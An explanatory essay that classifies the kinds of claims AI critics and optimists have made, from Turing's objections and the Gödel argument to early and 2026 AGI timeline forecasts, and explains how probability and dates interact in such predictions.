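# What critics of AI have predicted: impossibility, delay or uncertainty

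## What a critic of AI may be claiming

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines that can do work for which people need intelligence. It took its name from a 1956 research workshop at Dartmouth College. Its largest ambition has hardly changed since then and is to build human-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Many recent writers call this artificial general intelligence (AGI). The ambition has had critics for as long as it has had supporters. Popular accounts often credit those critics with a single prediction, that thinking machines are impossible.

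Critics of AI who sound alike can be making very different claims, and therefore different predictions. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, "not merely distant or difficult". In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) defends "responsible AI scepticism", doubting that AI will remake the world within a few years but refusing to assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could copy. If a machine matched people in every ability in 2090, Landgrebe and Smith would be wrong, but Williams could still be right.

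### Five kinds of claim

The strongest claim a critic can make about performance is an impossibility claim, that no machine, or no digital computer, could ever reach a stated level of it. An invented example is "No computer will ever be as good a diplomat as a good human diplomat." A method claim rules out only one approach, as in "Programs that learn by predicting text will never make good diplomats, though some other design might." A timeline claim is about when a machine will reach the stated level, or a date by which it will not have done so, as in "No machine will do a diplomat's job before 2080."

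A critic making an understanding claim holds that a machine would not really think or understand, however well it performed. Such a critic might say, "The machine may negotiate a flawless treaty, but it won't understand a word of it." Finally, a critic may suspend judgement on whether or when machines will manage a task, because the evidence does not settle it. This critic might say, "I don't know whether a machine will ever be a good diplomat, and nobody else is in a position to know either."

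A critic can make several of these claims at once, and they are easy to confuse. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) sorts doubters into "weak" sceptics, who dispute the forecast rate of progress, and "strong" sceptics, who think nobody can usefully predict technology over the long term. This is close to the distinction between a timeline claim and suspended judgement. But Fisher and Severini also count the philosopher John Searle as a strong sceptic, and they interpret him as arguing that non-biological intelligence is impossible. That claim is a prediction about the whole of the future, which a strong sceptic, by their definition, refuses to make. Their interpretation of Searle is also doubtful. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) points out that his best-known argument puts no limit on how well a machine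 could perform.

The level a claim addresses matters as much as the kind of claim it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels: what a system can do, whether organisations use it, and whether society changes as a result. It attributes much of the apparent disagreement about AGI to people having different targets in mind. In a 2023 survey it cites, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. An economist who expects AI to change the economy slowly is therefore saying little about what a machine will be able to do in a laboratory.

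### The senses of "impossible"

A critic who calls AI impossible may mean that no machine of any kind could achieve it. This is hard to maintain for someone who thinks of the brain as a physical system, since a builder might in principle copy it. A narrower claim is that digital computers cannot achieve it, though other kinds of device might. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is hard to classify partly because his 1965 attack on the field ended by pointing towards "non-digital automata".

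Landgrebe and Smith instead defend impossibility in practice. They argue that a computer runs an algorithm that carries out a mathematical model, so no amount of computing power will help where nobody can construct an adequate model. In their view, nobody can construct one of the human organism in its surroundings. Opponents reply with a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith doubt the principle. They also answer that such a simulation would need the governing equations and the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, and that nobody can obtain them. They do not claim that a computer that already had this information would be unable to simulate the brain's dynamics.

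Yet they describe their thesis as "modal and universal", and they word it as the claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI. That claim is stronger than their argument supports. They argue that human beings, with or without computers to help them, will never produce the necessary mathematics, which is a forecast about human beings. Their argument also covers only machines that run models, so it doesn't apply to a machine that runs none, such as one grown from living tissue.

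Formal results need the same scrutiny. Armstrong and colleagues discuss Bruce Edmonds's demonstration that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. This is compatible with a machine that outperforms every human in every situation humans will ever meet, so it rules out almost nothing that people hope for or fear from AI.

"It may be impossible" is a much weaker claim than "it is impossible", because it only gives failure some probability. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, by Davidson, estimates when AGI might arrive from little more than the effort researchers had put in since 1956 and their lack of success by the end of 2020. Its central estimate is an 8% chance by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Davidson thinks AGI is feasible in principle but still began with a 10% weight on its being impossible, or 20% in the most cautious version.

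### What would refute each claim

Armstrong and colleagues count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, where "falsifiable" means that some possible observation would show the statement to be wrong. On this definition impossibility results are predictions too. Their comparison is with the conservation of energy, from which it follows that every perpetual motion machine anyone builds will fail. They divide predictions about AI into four types:

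- Timelines and outcomes, which give dates for milestones. One of their examples is a forecast from 2011 that AI would be replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade.
- Scenarios, which are conditional: if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow.
- Plans, which are conditional on someone's carrying out a particular project, such as scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer.
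- Issues and metastatements, which cover obstacles to some or all approaches, and general statements about the field.

The claim that AI is impossible belongs to the last of the four types, and so does Deutsch's claim that nobody will build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology (the theory of knowledge). Deutsch leaves open the possibility of success if that condition is met, so the four types alone do not separate claims that AI is impossible from claims that it requires a different approach. They do show that much discussion of AI's future is not about dates. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions, only 95 of which gave a timeline.

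A single success would refute an impossibility claim, no matter who achieves it or how long it takes, but failure can't fully confirm the claim because the next attempt might work. What counts as a success depends on the scope of the claim. For example, a thinking machine made of cultured neurons would refute a critic who had ruled out all thinking machines, but not one who had ruled out only digital ones.

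Someone can refute a method claim only by succeeding with the method the critic named. If engineers reach the goal with a different method, the critic may even feel vindicated. But it can be hard to decide what a method includes. Suppose a program that learned from text also searches through alternatives, runs calculations and checks its answers with separate software. If it reaches the stated level, the critic and the engineers may well disagree about which part was responsible.

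Events can refute a prediction that AI will succeed by 2050, or that it won't succeed before then. Many forecasters now give probabilities instead, and a single event cannot strictly refute a probability between zero and one, though it can embarrass the forecaster. Williams recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would score at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This happened in July 2025. The result doesn't refute their forecast, but a few more like it would be good reason to stop relying on these forecasters.

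No observation of a machine's behaviour can refute the claim that it lacks understanding. Armstrong and Sotala note that Searle's argument would survive even if an AI behaved exactly like a human being. They still try to derive a testable prediction from it. If one project used advanced algorithms and another used modified human brains, someone who accepts Searle's argument should expect the brain project to be more likely to produce something that seems conscious, because seeming conscious is easier for a thing that is conscious. This is a fair test of the intuitions around the argument, but a believer could still hold the claim if the prediction failed.

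Events cannot refute suspended judgement either, though for a different reason. If human-level machines arrived next year, a critic who had declined to make a prediction would not have said anything false. An opponent would have to show that the evidence had already been good enough to settle the question, for instance by pointing to a forecasting method with a strong record on similar questions.

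### How a date can hide a doubt

A forecast of when something will happen has two parts, and forecasters often report only one. The first is p, the chance that it ever happens. The second is G(t), the chance that it happens by year t if it ever happens. The overall chance that it happens by year t is p × G(t).

Suppose G rises evenly from zero in 2026 to one in 2126. It reaches one half in 2076, so that is the median year "if it happens at all", whatever the value of p. The overall median is the year in which p × G(t) reaches one half. Since G(t) is (t − 2026)/100, that year is 2026 + 50/p, as long as this is no later than 2126.

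| Chance that it ever happens (p) | Median year if it happens at all | Chance by 2076 | Overall median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2076 | 47.5% | about 2079 |
| 0.6 | 2076 | 30% | about 2109 |
| 0.4 | 2076 | 20% | none |

If p, the probability that AI ever succeeds, is 0.4, the chance of success by any given year can't exceed 40%, so there is no year by which success is more likely than not. Two people could both answer "2076" when asked when AI will succeed, even if one is nearly sure it will and the other thinks it probably never will.

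Readers can make the same mistake with real surveys, especially when respondents are told to assume success before giving a date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel of experts' forecasts of whether and when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The definition was demanding. AGI had to outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a comparable cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. If it occurs, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the overall median around 2057. This figure is rough, since the median chance and the median date may come from different experts. Quoting 2050 alone leaves out the 20%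 chance that the event does not occur this century.

A critic can give a low probability that a kind of AI will be built without doubting that it is possible. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts separately whether digital minds, meaning computer systems with subjective experience, are possible and whether anyone will create them. The median answers were a 90% chance that they are possible in principle, 73% that they will ever exist, 65% that they will exist by 2100 and 50% by 2050. The gap between 90% and 73% allows for digital minds being possible but never created, perhaps because of regulation or an earlier catastrophe. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contained too many people who find digital minds plausible, so the distinction between the questions is more useful than the exact numbers.

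Medical statisticians have a well-developed version of the same arithmetic, because some patients relapse after treatment and others never will. In *A Weibull mixture cure frailty model for high-dimensional covariates*, the share of people who have not had the event by time t is 1 − p + p × S(t), where S(t) is the share still waiting among those who will eventually have it. This share levels off at 1 − p instead of falling to zero. One minus this share is p × G(t). *No cure for cure models* describes the time of the event for a cured patient as effectively infinite.

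Until AI achieves something, the evidence looks the same whether it will do so later or never. *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* centres on the same difficulty in medical studies, where a cured patient and one who will relapse after the study ends have identical records. Statisticians address it by following many patients for long enough to see the survival curve flatten, but AI has only one history and so has no such curve.

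Years without success are some evidence of impossibility, and how much they should change a person's view depends on what that person expected. In the example above, someone who starts with p at 0.6 and sees no success by 2076 should lower it to about 0.43, while someone who starts at 0.95 should lower it only to about 0.90. The expected speed of success also matters, and decades of failure are strong evidence of impossibility only for people who had expected quick success. Davidson ran the same kind of update on the actual record, starting with a 20% weight on AGI's being impossible. If the chance of success in the first year of research was initially put at 1 in 300, the failures up to 2020 raised that weight only to 23%. If it was put at 1 in 10, they raised the weight to 67%.

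This arithmetic doesn't treat a late date as a sign of doubt. Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, are both certain that human-level machines will arrive, and both give 2150 as the median year. Ana has a detailed argument that the work will take that long, and spreads her probability evenly between 2140 and 2160. Ben has very little idea when it will happen, and spreads his evenly from 2026 to 2274. Ben therefore gives success by 2060 a chance of about 14%, while Ana gives it zero. Ana is highly confident in her forecast, and she is claiming neither that human-level machines are impossible nor that their arrival is uncertain.

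## What the optimists claimed, and how firmly

Optimists about AI also make claims of very different strength. An optimist may hold that human-level machines are possible in principle, that somebody will build them, or that somebody will build them by a certain date. Some researchers in the 1950s and 1960s expected them by about 1980. They were wrong about the date, but that left the question of whether such machines were possible almost as open as before.

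### Possible in principle

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed the Dartmouth workshop, in which ten men would spend two months working from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence "can in principle be so precisely described that a machine can ...". By calling this a conjecture, they presented it as plausible but unproved. The words "in principle" set aside cost, time and the builders' skill, so a reader could accept the conjecture and still think such a machine was centuries away.

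The organisers did set a time for a smaller goal. They thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" in one summer on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues class the proposal as a plan and call its predictions very wrong, because every task on the list proved much harder than the organisers had expected and was still unfinished in 2014. That seems harsh, since the organisers had set out only to attempt all the tasks and make a significant advance on at least one. McCarthy conceded in 2006 that the participants had mostly kept to their own research, but he also pointed to important work from that time, including the Logic Theorist, an early program that proved theorems in logic.

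Armstrong and colleagues have a better case about what the organisers left out. They find nothing reckless in the full proposal, noting that some of the organisers had built working computers and that the plan divided the problem sensibly into parts. But they object that it didn't warn that some of the parts might turn out to be very hard. The IBM 701, a computer Rochester had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory, or about nine kilobytes. Anyone who expected a machine of that size to be intelligent was assuming that intelligence doesn't require most of the brain's processing.

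Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman discussed whether AI was possible in *Computers and Thought*, their 1963 anthology of AI papers. Creative Computing (1977) printed a popular version of the argument, adapted from their introduction and another article in the book. It compares AI with flight. People wasted much effort on machines that flapped their wings like birds, and succeeded once they understood, however imperfectly, how air moving over a wing lifts it. A bird flies by natural laws, and people may come to understand the brain's processes in the same way. Once they do, "there is no reason why man won't be able to duplicate" the brain's powers in a computer.

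This is an argument from the lack of any known barrier. It is a fair reply to a critic who declares AI impossible without naming an obstacle, and it gets stronger the longer people search for one without success. But it does not prove that no barrier exists. It also assumes that a computer is the right sort of device for copying a brain. It applies only once people understand the brain's processes, and it includes no estimate of how long that will take. An enthusiast for flying machines could have made the same argument equally well in 1500, four centuries before the first aeroplane, and in 1900, three years before it.

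### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He claimed this would happen but only hinted at when. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early predictions to their original sources in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* and finds it unclear what Simon meant by this one.

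Simon then made four much more definite predictions, each with a ten-year limit. Dreyfus (1965) reprinted them in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* and hoped that researchers would meet in November 1967 to compare them with reality.

| Predicted for 1967 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A digital computer will be the world's chess champion, if the rules let it compete | A computer beat the world champion in 1997, about 30 years late |
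| A digital computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | Met by November 2026 at the latest |
| A digital computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date |
| Psychologists will write most of their theories as computer programs, or as qualitative statements about such programs | Not met in 1967, and open to interpretation since |

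The chess prediction is the easiest to check. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga) recounts how IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997. Some people denied that this settled the matter. In a mailing-list post that October, *Re: Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, Crocker (1997) argued that IBM had tuned the machine to beat Kasparov in particular, and that it would probably have failed in the qualifying rounds for the championship. Chess programs have since become so much stronger than any human player that the objection affects only the date at which the prediction came true.

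Whether the prediction about the theorem has come true depends on what counts as important and how much of the discovery was the machine's. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had stood for 167 years, is clearly important. AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of it in November 2026, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The same article describes human researchers as still supplying the initial strategies, so a strict judge might question whether the word "discover" applies. Lesser theorems may well have met the prediction earlier.

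The remaining two predictions are too vague for anyone to date their fulfillment. Simon did not say which critics had to approve of the music, or how many. The prediction about psychology concerns how psychologists write their theories, which depends on academic fashion as well as on what machines can do. A generous reader could count much of modern cognitive psychology, with its talk of storing and processing information, as qualitative statements about programs.

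Newell had been far more cautious in 1955, when he suspended judgement on his own suggestions for a chess program, describing them as so complicated that nobody could predict whether they would work. By 1958 he and Simon, with their colleague Cliff Shaw, had the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work of formal logic. They also had a chess program, though they admitted that it still contained errors. Based on these programs, they repeated the predictions about theorems and music, and wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs was necessary. They assumed that the unsolved problems resembled the solved ones. In October 1960 the chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice.

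Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, made a similar leap in 1960, when he wrote that hardly an expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Such confidence had opponents from the start. The mathematician Richard Bellman wrote to the journal that had published Simon's address, and in their *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (Simon and Newell, 1958) the two men summarised his opinion of their predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

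### Dates for human-level machines

Simon's most quoted prediction, from 1960, is that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. It appears in a passage about which jobs people would still have in 1980. Simon expected this to depend on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work at which its advantage is greatest, or its disadvantage smallest. He thought people would keep jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, along with some kinds of problem solving.

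Muehlhauser takes this as a reason to doubt that Simon had anything like human-level machine intelligence in mind. The passage is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job even if machines do it better. Suppose a machine can process 100 forms in an hour or clear two plots of rough ground, while a person can process ten forms or clear one plot. The machine is better at both, but it could process 50 forms in the time it takes to clear a plot, while the person could process only ten, so it makes sense to leave the ground to the person. Simon could therefore have believed both that machines would be able to do everything and that people would still have work. The context does show that he wasn't predicting the end of human employment by 1980. It doesn't show whether he imagined one machine with all these abilities or a different machine for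 each kind of work. Machines did not gain the abilities he predicted by the date he gave.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, stated his uncertainty more carefully. In 1959 he thought it "odds on", or more likely than not, that someone would build a "really useful artificial brain" within a hundred years. If someone did, he guessed it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means between about 1972 and 1989. He thus estimated the chance of success separately from its date, whereas many later forecasters conflated the two.

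His central date then moved back by sixteen years between 1962 and 1970. In 1962 he guessed that a machine that could design better machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, before the end of the century. By 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years.

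Minsky's language became firmer over the same decade. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. He died in 2016, but he had claimed only that this might happen. In 1967 he said he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, he was wrong by the late 1990s.

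Simon's and Good's forecasts of twenty years were typical. Armstrong and colleagues found that over a third of the dated predictions in their 1950–2012 database put AI 15 to 25 years away. But some enthusiasts of Simon and Good's time were much less definite. In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. He reckoned this left about 15 years for people and computers to work in close partnership, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

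### The quotation in *Life*

Minsky may not have made one of the boldest predictions credited to him. In a 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that in "three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", and that its powers would be "incalculable" a few months after it reached genius level.

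Muehlhauser collects reasons for doubting the quotation attributed to Minsky. Minsky denied the statement when he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach during the article's preparation, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name as "Shaky", called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing", and wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months without a signal from Earth, when it could barely get along a straight corridor.

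This is good evidence that Darrach was careless, but it is weaker evidence of what Minsky believed. Minsky had an obvious interest in disowning a prediction that failed. He later said he had shared McCarthy's opinion at the time that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to 400 years (McCarthy said "five to 500" in 1977), but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing such a range dates from 1981. Minsky's published statement of 1967 is a safer guide to his views, and it is also optimistic.

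### The forecasts of 2026

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* in October 2026 that he now expects AGI in two to three years (24matins, *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028*, 2026). His earlier estimate was three to five years (Hunt, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, 2026). By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). But he has also proposed an "Einstein Test", which a system would pass by working out general relativity from only what people knew in 1911. Hardly any human could do that, so his forecast is much bolder if the test is the standard for AGI.

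Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, prefers to give a probability. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate, as the news site Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He uses the term for a system that can do the kinds of mental work that people typically can. On the provisional figure, he leaves a 35% chance that it will take longer or never happen. Simon and Newell in 1957 and Minsky in 1967 said flatly what would happen, and left no such room. (Good, with his "odds on" and "more probable than not", was the exception.)

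Such people have a better recent record than the pioneers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that most forecasters, including AI experts, had expected too little. Those who expected too much were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they were only slightly too optimistic. Advances they predicted in six months generally took six to 18. Extending Hassabis's estimate in the same proportion would give two to nine years, but Todd's test covers much shorter periods and nothing as hard to recognise as AGI.

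Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has left an unusually full record of changing his mind. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, set it out in January 2026 in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, drawing mostly on his earlier statements.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median year for AGI |
|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 |
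| November 2020 | 2030 |
| August 2021 | 2029 |
| December 2022 | 2027 |
| February 2025 | 2028 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 |

The first two entries are rough, because Kokotajlo had given only the probability of human-level AI by 2040, first 30% and then 40%. The November 2020 entry refers to a "point of no return" rather than to AGI. The AI Futures Project now uses "AGI" for a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is more than most definitions require.

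Several newspapers made Kokotajlo's later revisions look larger than they were. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. That was the year they thought most likely, but their median dates were later. The most likely year and the median differ when a forecast has a long tail. Someone who gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later years, has 2027 as the most likely year but 2030 as the median. The newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median and reported a long delay. Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030.

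But in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, he and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their medians for AGI about a year and a half earlier, chiefly because AI systems were improving at programming faster than they had expected. Their estimates depended heavily on the assumptions in their model. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had warned in a February note, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), that one parameter could shift the date of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2049. By August the AI Futures Project had added two other methods of estimating that date. All three gave similar answers, and the forecasters felt "somewhat more confident".

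Within three months they had to revise their forecast again. METR had estimated how fast the AI company Anthropic was now making progress, and from this Kokotajlo's group calculated that AI was speeding up the work by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of so large an effect by November at less than 4%. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a post that Kokotajlo co-wrote, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development down by much. Kokotajlo has moved his forecast both earlier and later in response to new evidence, as a forecaster should, but a median that has moved so often is weak evidence for any particular year.

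Other people also drop the probabilities when they repeat his forecasts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduces a debate between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Patel first reports that Erdil sees around a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. A few lines later, Patel writes that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year".

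## Arguments that no computer could match the human mind

Some critics argued that machines could never equal people even before AI had a name. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950), the British mathematician who had worked out what computers can and cannot compute, listed nine objections to thinking machines and answered each one. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and replaced it with a test called the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

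### Turing's nine objections

The objections make several kinds of claim, although Turing did not sort them in this way.

| Objection | The critic's reasoning | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Theological | Thinking requires an immortal soul, which God gives to people and not to machines | Understanding |
| "Heads in the sand" | Thinking machines would be dreadful, so let us hope they cannot exist | None (a wish) |
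| Mathematical | Theorems of logic limit every digital computer but not the human intellect | Impossibility, for digital computers |
| Consciousness | A machine might write a sonnet, but it would not feel anything or know what it had written | Understanding |
| Various disabilities | No machine will ever be kind, fall in love, learn from experience or do some other thing | Impossibility, sometimes understanding in disguise |
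| Lady Lovelace's | Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a computer designed in the 1830s, cannot originate anything | A claim about one machine, which others later turned into an impossibility claim |
| Continuity of the nervous system | Nerves vary continuously, so a machine that moves in separate steps cannot mimic them | Impossibility, for digital computers |
| Informality of behaviour | No set of rules covers everything a person should do, so people are not machines | Impossibility, by implication |
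| Extrasensory perception | A telepath could answer questions that a machine could only guess at | Impossibility |

Five of the nine objections are arguments that a computer could not do everything a person can. That proportion is not evidence of what critics believed in 1950, because Turing chose the objections and worded most of them himself. He said people seldom expressed the "heads in the sand" objection openly, and he doubted that anyone had put the argument from informality quite as he did. His list also reflects his own interests. He considered the argument from extrasensory perception "quite a strong one" and suggested putting the players in a "telepathy-proof room", because he believed the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming. Few scientists would accept that evidence today.

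Turing's reply to claims that machines could never do certain things has aged better. He wrote that people usually offer no support for such claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, did one narrow job each and were useless for anything else. He put many of these limitations down to a lack of memory.

Lovelace's claim was narrower than her reputation suggests. She wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. The physicist Douglas Hartree commented in 1949 that this did not rule out building a machine that could think for itself, and he left open whether anyone could. Turing agreed, and thought Lovelace had merely lacked evidence that the engine could originate anything. Even so, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy,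 2026) groups her remark with arguments that no computer could reach human-level language, a much stronger claim than she made.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years it would be possible to program a computer with a memory of about 10^9 binary digits (125 megabytes) to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. He estimated that sixty programmers working for fifty years might write the program by hand, if they discarded none of their work, but he preferred to build a simple "child" machine and teach it. Ordinary computers had that much memory by 2000, but no program could play the game that well. Language models have since done so, using far more memory than he predicted.

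He presented all this as conjecture, and admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views. His forecast was also about a five-minute conversation. He wrote only that we may hope machines will eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", and gave no date.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The mathematical objection became the best-known argument for impossibility after the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas published a full version in 1961. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed it further in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

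Both men relied on a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements from them, all precise enough for a machine to check every step. A system is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its opposite. For any consistent system that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G, that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If the system contained a proof of G, it would also contain a proof that this proof exists, which contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, so G is true. Gödel also showed that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

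Lucas's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A computer that produces statements of arithmetic is equivalent to a formal system, because fixed rules determine everything it can produce.
2. If that system is consistent, the computer can never produce the system's own Gödel statement.
3. A human mathematician can see that the Gödel statement is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore do something that the computer cannot. The same reasoning works against every computer, so no computer is equivalent to a human mind.

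The argument's weak point is the claim that the mathematician can see that the Gödel statement is true. Gödel proved only that it is true if the system is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960, in reply to an earlier version of the argument, that a machine can prove this conditional statement too. To do better than the machine, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent, which may be impossible with a complicated system. Even experts get this wrong. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years constructing a formal system for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that it contained a contradiction.

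Lucas knew that people contradict themselves, but he argued that their contradictions are slips, which they correct once they notice them. This fairly describes a careful mathematician, but being willing to correct mistakes does not show that none are left. An engineer could also program a machine to withdraw its statements when they conflict.

Suppose a mathematician's reasoning followed a formal system. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, she could not use that reasoning to prove that it was consistent. She might trust it because it had worked well in the past, but a machine could trust its own reasoning on the same grounds. Claiming that she has a better way of knowing assumes that her mind is not a formal system, which is what Lucas set out to prove.

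Penrose tried to repair this step. He argued that if mathematicians relied on a procedure they could know to be sound, they could use Gödel's theorem to go beyond it, so they cannot be relying on such a procedure. Their procedure might still contain errors, or be sound but too complicated for anyone to recognise as sound, but Penrose found both possibilities implausible. Putnam, reviewing *Shadows of the Mind*, thought that Penrose had not dealt with programs too complicated for people to grasp. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself drew the more cautious conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. He favoured the first alternative but did not claim to have proved it.

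Turing answered this objection eleven years before Lucas's paper. He stated it using his own result about computers. If a computer is given a description of a machine and asked, "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes' to any question?", then for some machines it will either answer wrongly or never answer. Turing replied that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of such limits, and that people are wrong too often themselves to be pleased when a machine is wrong. He added that a person who outdoes one machine on a question has not outdone every machine, since another might answer it correctly. *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) quotes another passage, in which he observed that the argument depends on the machine making no errors, and that this "is not a requirement for intelligence".

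In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley applied the same reasoning to a person. His example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself. Nobody would conclude from this that Lucas was less intelligent than his readers.

Armstrong and colleagues find a hidden assumption in the argument, that a real program on a real computer is more like a perfect logician than like a human being. A perfect logician would instantly know everything that follows from its axioms, and a single contradiction would lead it to accept every statement, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. People hold contradictory beliefs without accepting every statement, and programs can too. Logicians have devised systems, such as relevance logic, in which a contradiction has only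 limited consequences.

Even if the argument were sound, it would rule out very little that a machine might do. A consistent machine that never makes a mistake could not answer every question in arithmetic, but there is no evidence that any person could either. The machine could still be a better diplomat, chemist or mathematician than anyone alive. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the argument puts no limit on the performance of intelligent machines. They draw from it only the much weaker prediction that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI.

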